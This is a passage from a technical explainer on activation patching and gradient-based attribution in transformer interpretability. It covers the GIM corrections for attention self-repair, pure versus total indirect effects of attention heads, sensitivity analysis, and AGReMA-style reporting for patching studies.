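Each term is small if position k has little weight or if it affects the logit in the same way as position j. When all the positions with substantial weight carry the same information, every term is small, so the gradient is close to zero even though those positions together determine the output.

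The exact softmax calculation in AtP\* does not solve this for a single key, because the true effect of changing one key really is close to zero. Edin and colleagues aim for a different estimand, the effect of changing several scores together. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

1. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly.
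2. It treats normalization factors as constants, which removes the repair caused by rescaling.
3. It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

For the first change, suppose three positions have scores of 4, 4 and 0, and only the first two carry the answer, so their g values are 1, 1 and 0. At the normal temperature of 1, the weights are 0.496, 0.496 and 0.009, and the formula gives the first score a gradient of 0.0045. At the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues use, the third weight rises to 0.063 and the gradient to 0.030, ignoring a constant factor shared by all scores. The gradient is larger because raising the first score now takes more weight from the third position, so the formula is less likely to miss that the first two positions matter.

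The third change prevents double counting. When X = 3, a query of 4X and a key of 5X have a product of 180. Setting X to zero removes all 180, but the ordinary gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the full product once for the query and once for the key. Halving the estimate corrects this, but it introduces an error when a component feeds only the query, because the ordinary estimate is already right in that case. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for such cases.

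They found attention self-repair in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and data set. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together usually did more damage than the two separate ablations combined. The adjusted gradients were also closer to the joint effect than ordinary gradients were.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits, GIM scored 2.13 on average. The next-best method with results for every task scored 1.56, and ordinary gradient-based edge patching scored 0.93. GIM ranked first in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and task. The exception was IOI in GPT-2 small, where patching every connection individually scored 2.30 and GIM scored 2.24.

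These scores average faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that a circuit recovers, over circuits of different sizes. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so a score above 2 means that they favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. A method can achieve this by leaving out components that oppose the answer, such as negative name movers. The ability to exclude them is a real strength, but the resulting circuits don't reproduce what the intact model computes.

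On a second measure, which penalizes circuits for performing better than the model as well as worse, GIM did only about as well as the best earlier gradient method. Edin and colleagues object that this measure lowers a method's score for correctly identifying opposing components.

The temperature change, which corrects for attention self-repair, may also account for little of GIM's advantage. Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the related task of identifying the words that matter most to an answer, removing each of its changes in turn. For yes-or-no questions in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.09 without the halving and to 0.37 without constant normalization, but only to 0.53 without the temperature change. For some other combinations of model and dataset, GIM did better without the temperature change.

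GIM assumes that an intervention always changes all the interacting scores together. Edin and colleagues call this naive, because an early component can affect one score or several, depending on the component and the input. They also chose the temperature by trial and error on two data sets, so it has no theoretical basis.

| Correction | Problem it addresses | What remains uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
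| Exact softmax in AtP\* | Saturated attention | Weight that moves between similar positions |
| GradDrop | Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel | The size of the effect, and dormant backups |
| Higher softmax temperature in GIM | Weight that moves between similar positions | Backup heads in later layers |
| Constant normalization in GIM | Rescaling after a loss | Responses of later heads and MLPs |
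| Halved gradients in GIM | Double counting in products | Components that feed only one of the two factors |

None of these methods replaces the procedure for a single component. They are best used to choose which components deserve it.

### Whether to remove the interaction

The argument for removing interaction is that a circuit diagram should describe individual parts. If a head's score changes whenever other heads do, it describes the head in its surroundings rather than the head alone. The PIE partly avoids this because it holds everything outside the head's own paths at baseline. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that a truly modular description of a component would have to explain and control for interactions.

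The argument against using the pure indirect effect (PIE) is that some heads work only in combination with others. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, with unrelated names as the baseline, ranking by total indirect effect (TIE) puts all nine heads that detect the repeated name in the top 26. Ranking by PIE keeps only one of them in the top 26, and the others fall as low as 139th out of 144. The model needs these heads, so a circuit without them would be wrong.

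TIE rankings have the opposite weakness. They move the four backups that resemble ordinary name movers down from places 4–12 to places 15–128. But the PIE does not really solve the problem of finding backups, because both rankings make 11.2 look harmful, even though it gains more than any other backup when the name movers fail.

One compromise is to split the interaction evenly between the head and the rest of the network. For the invented head, this gives (0.8 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.65 logits, which is not the answer to any of the four questions. Another option is to treat the head and its backup as a single mediator. Noising both lowers the output by 2.4 logits. This describes the pair well but no longer shows that one of them normally produces the effect, and the pair can still interact with the rest of the network.

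Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend keeping the interaction and reporting it as a finding, following Ikram and VanderWeele's advice for epidemiology. Its size can indicate that a conclusion depends on the prompt, and its sign can suggest which heads depend on each other. They caution that they could interpret the signs in the IOI circuit because earlier work had established distinct roles for its heads. When many components share a function, an interaction may be a mixture with no clear meaning.

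We find this recommendation convincing for most purposes. We would leave the interaction out only when asking what a component could do alone, and even then reporting it takes no extra work.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis asks how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a result. Imai and colleagues do this with a single number, ρ, the correlation between the error terms in the equations for the mediator and the outcome. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero, while a hidden common cause of mediator and outcome would make it positive or negative. For a linear model without interaction, the mediated effect at a given ρ is:

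effect = β × (s_Y / s_M) × [r - ρ × √((1 - r²) / (1 - ρ²))]

β is the treatment's effect on the mediator. After accounting for the treatment, the mediator and the outcome have standard deviations s_M and s_Y and correlation r. If β is 2, the standard deviations are equal and r is 0.5, the indirect effect is 1.0 when ρ is zero, 0.46 when ρ is 0.3, and zero when ρ is 0.5. In general, the indirect effect is zero exactly when ρ equals r. The researcher cannot use the data to rule out any value of ρ between -1 and 1, and so has to judge which values are plausible.

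*Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes* applies this method to the supply of doctors in Australia. The estimated effect through migration was -0.03 for areas exposed to bushfires, and it reached zero at a ρ of about 0.10. Very weak confounding could therefore explain this estimate, and its confidence interval of -0.08 to 0.01 already included zero.

The mediational E-value is a related measure that expresses the same idea as a risk ratio. In *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a German study of older workers, a hidden confounder would need a risk ratio of about 1.92 with both the mediators and physical health to explain away the indirect effect among women, and 3.06 among men.

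These methods could help an analyst who has only saved activations to work with, but they would not recover a contribution that a backup hides, because a backup is not a hidden common cause. The formula above also assumes that the PIE and TIE are equal, which would be a poor assumption for a name mover.

A patching experiment has no ρ to vary, but researchers can vary their own choices in the same way. Suppose a circuit includes every head with an effect of at least 1 logit. The invented head has a TIE of 0.8, so it is excluded. It would be included if freezing prevented just 0.2 of the 1.5 logits that its backup restores, or 13% of the response. Readers should know that its exclusion depends almost entirely on letting the backup respond. Researchers should also check and report how much their conclusions depend on the baseline prompt, the replacement value and the outcome measure.

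### What to report

Mediation studies of people often leave out information readers need to judge them. According to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, one review found that fewer than 15% of studies conceptually justified the proposed pathway, and another found that more than half measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time, which makes it hard to know which affected the other. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* found that most studies stated the main effect of interest but gave no estimate of the relationship between mediator and outcome.

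Lee, Cashin and colleagues (2021), in *A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies*, responded with a checklist known as AGReMA. It has 25 items for studies mainly about mediation and a short version with nine for studies where mediation is secondary. Nineteen experts rated the possible items over three rounds, and a smaller group settled the final list. Several items carry over to patching with little change:

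| AGReMA item | What a patching study could report |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Whether the aim is to find components or to measure the size of their effects |
| Effects of interest | The formula for each effect, since "indirect effect" can mean the PIE or the TIE |
| Causal assumptions | What differs between the prompts, and which later components were free to respond |
| Measurement | The component, token positions, replacement value and outcome scale |
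| Statistical methods, including interaction terms | INT for each prompt pair, or the reason for leaving it out |
| Sensitivity analyses | Results with other baselines, replacement values and frozen sets |
| Estimates and uncertainty | Averages, the spread across prompt pairs, and how the error bars were calculated |

The first item matters especially for gradient methods. AtP\* may be enough to find components, but a study that reports effect sizes needs real patching.

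In *A New Tool for Reporting Mediation Analyses* (2022), VanderWeele, Cashin, McAuley and Lee present AGReMA as an aid to reflection and education, not a standard for journals to impose. They note that the vast majority of mediation papers do not discuss their assumptions, and hope that working through a checklist will make researchers notice the assumptions they are making.

Patching studies can also publish the outcome of every run for every prompt pair, which medical studies rarely can. A reader who disagrees with the choice of estimand can use the seven outcomes in the worked example to calculate a different one.
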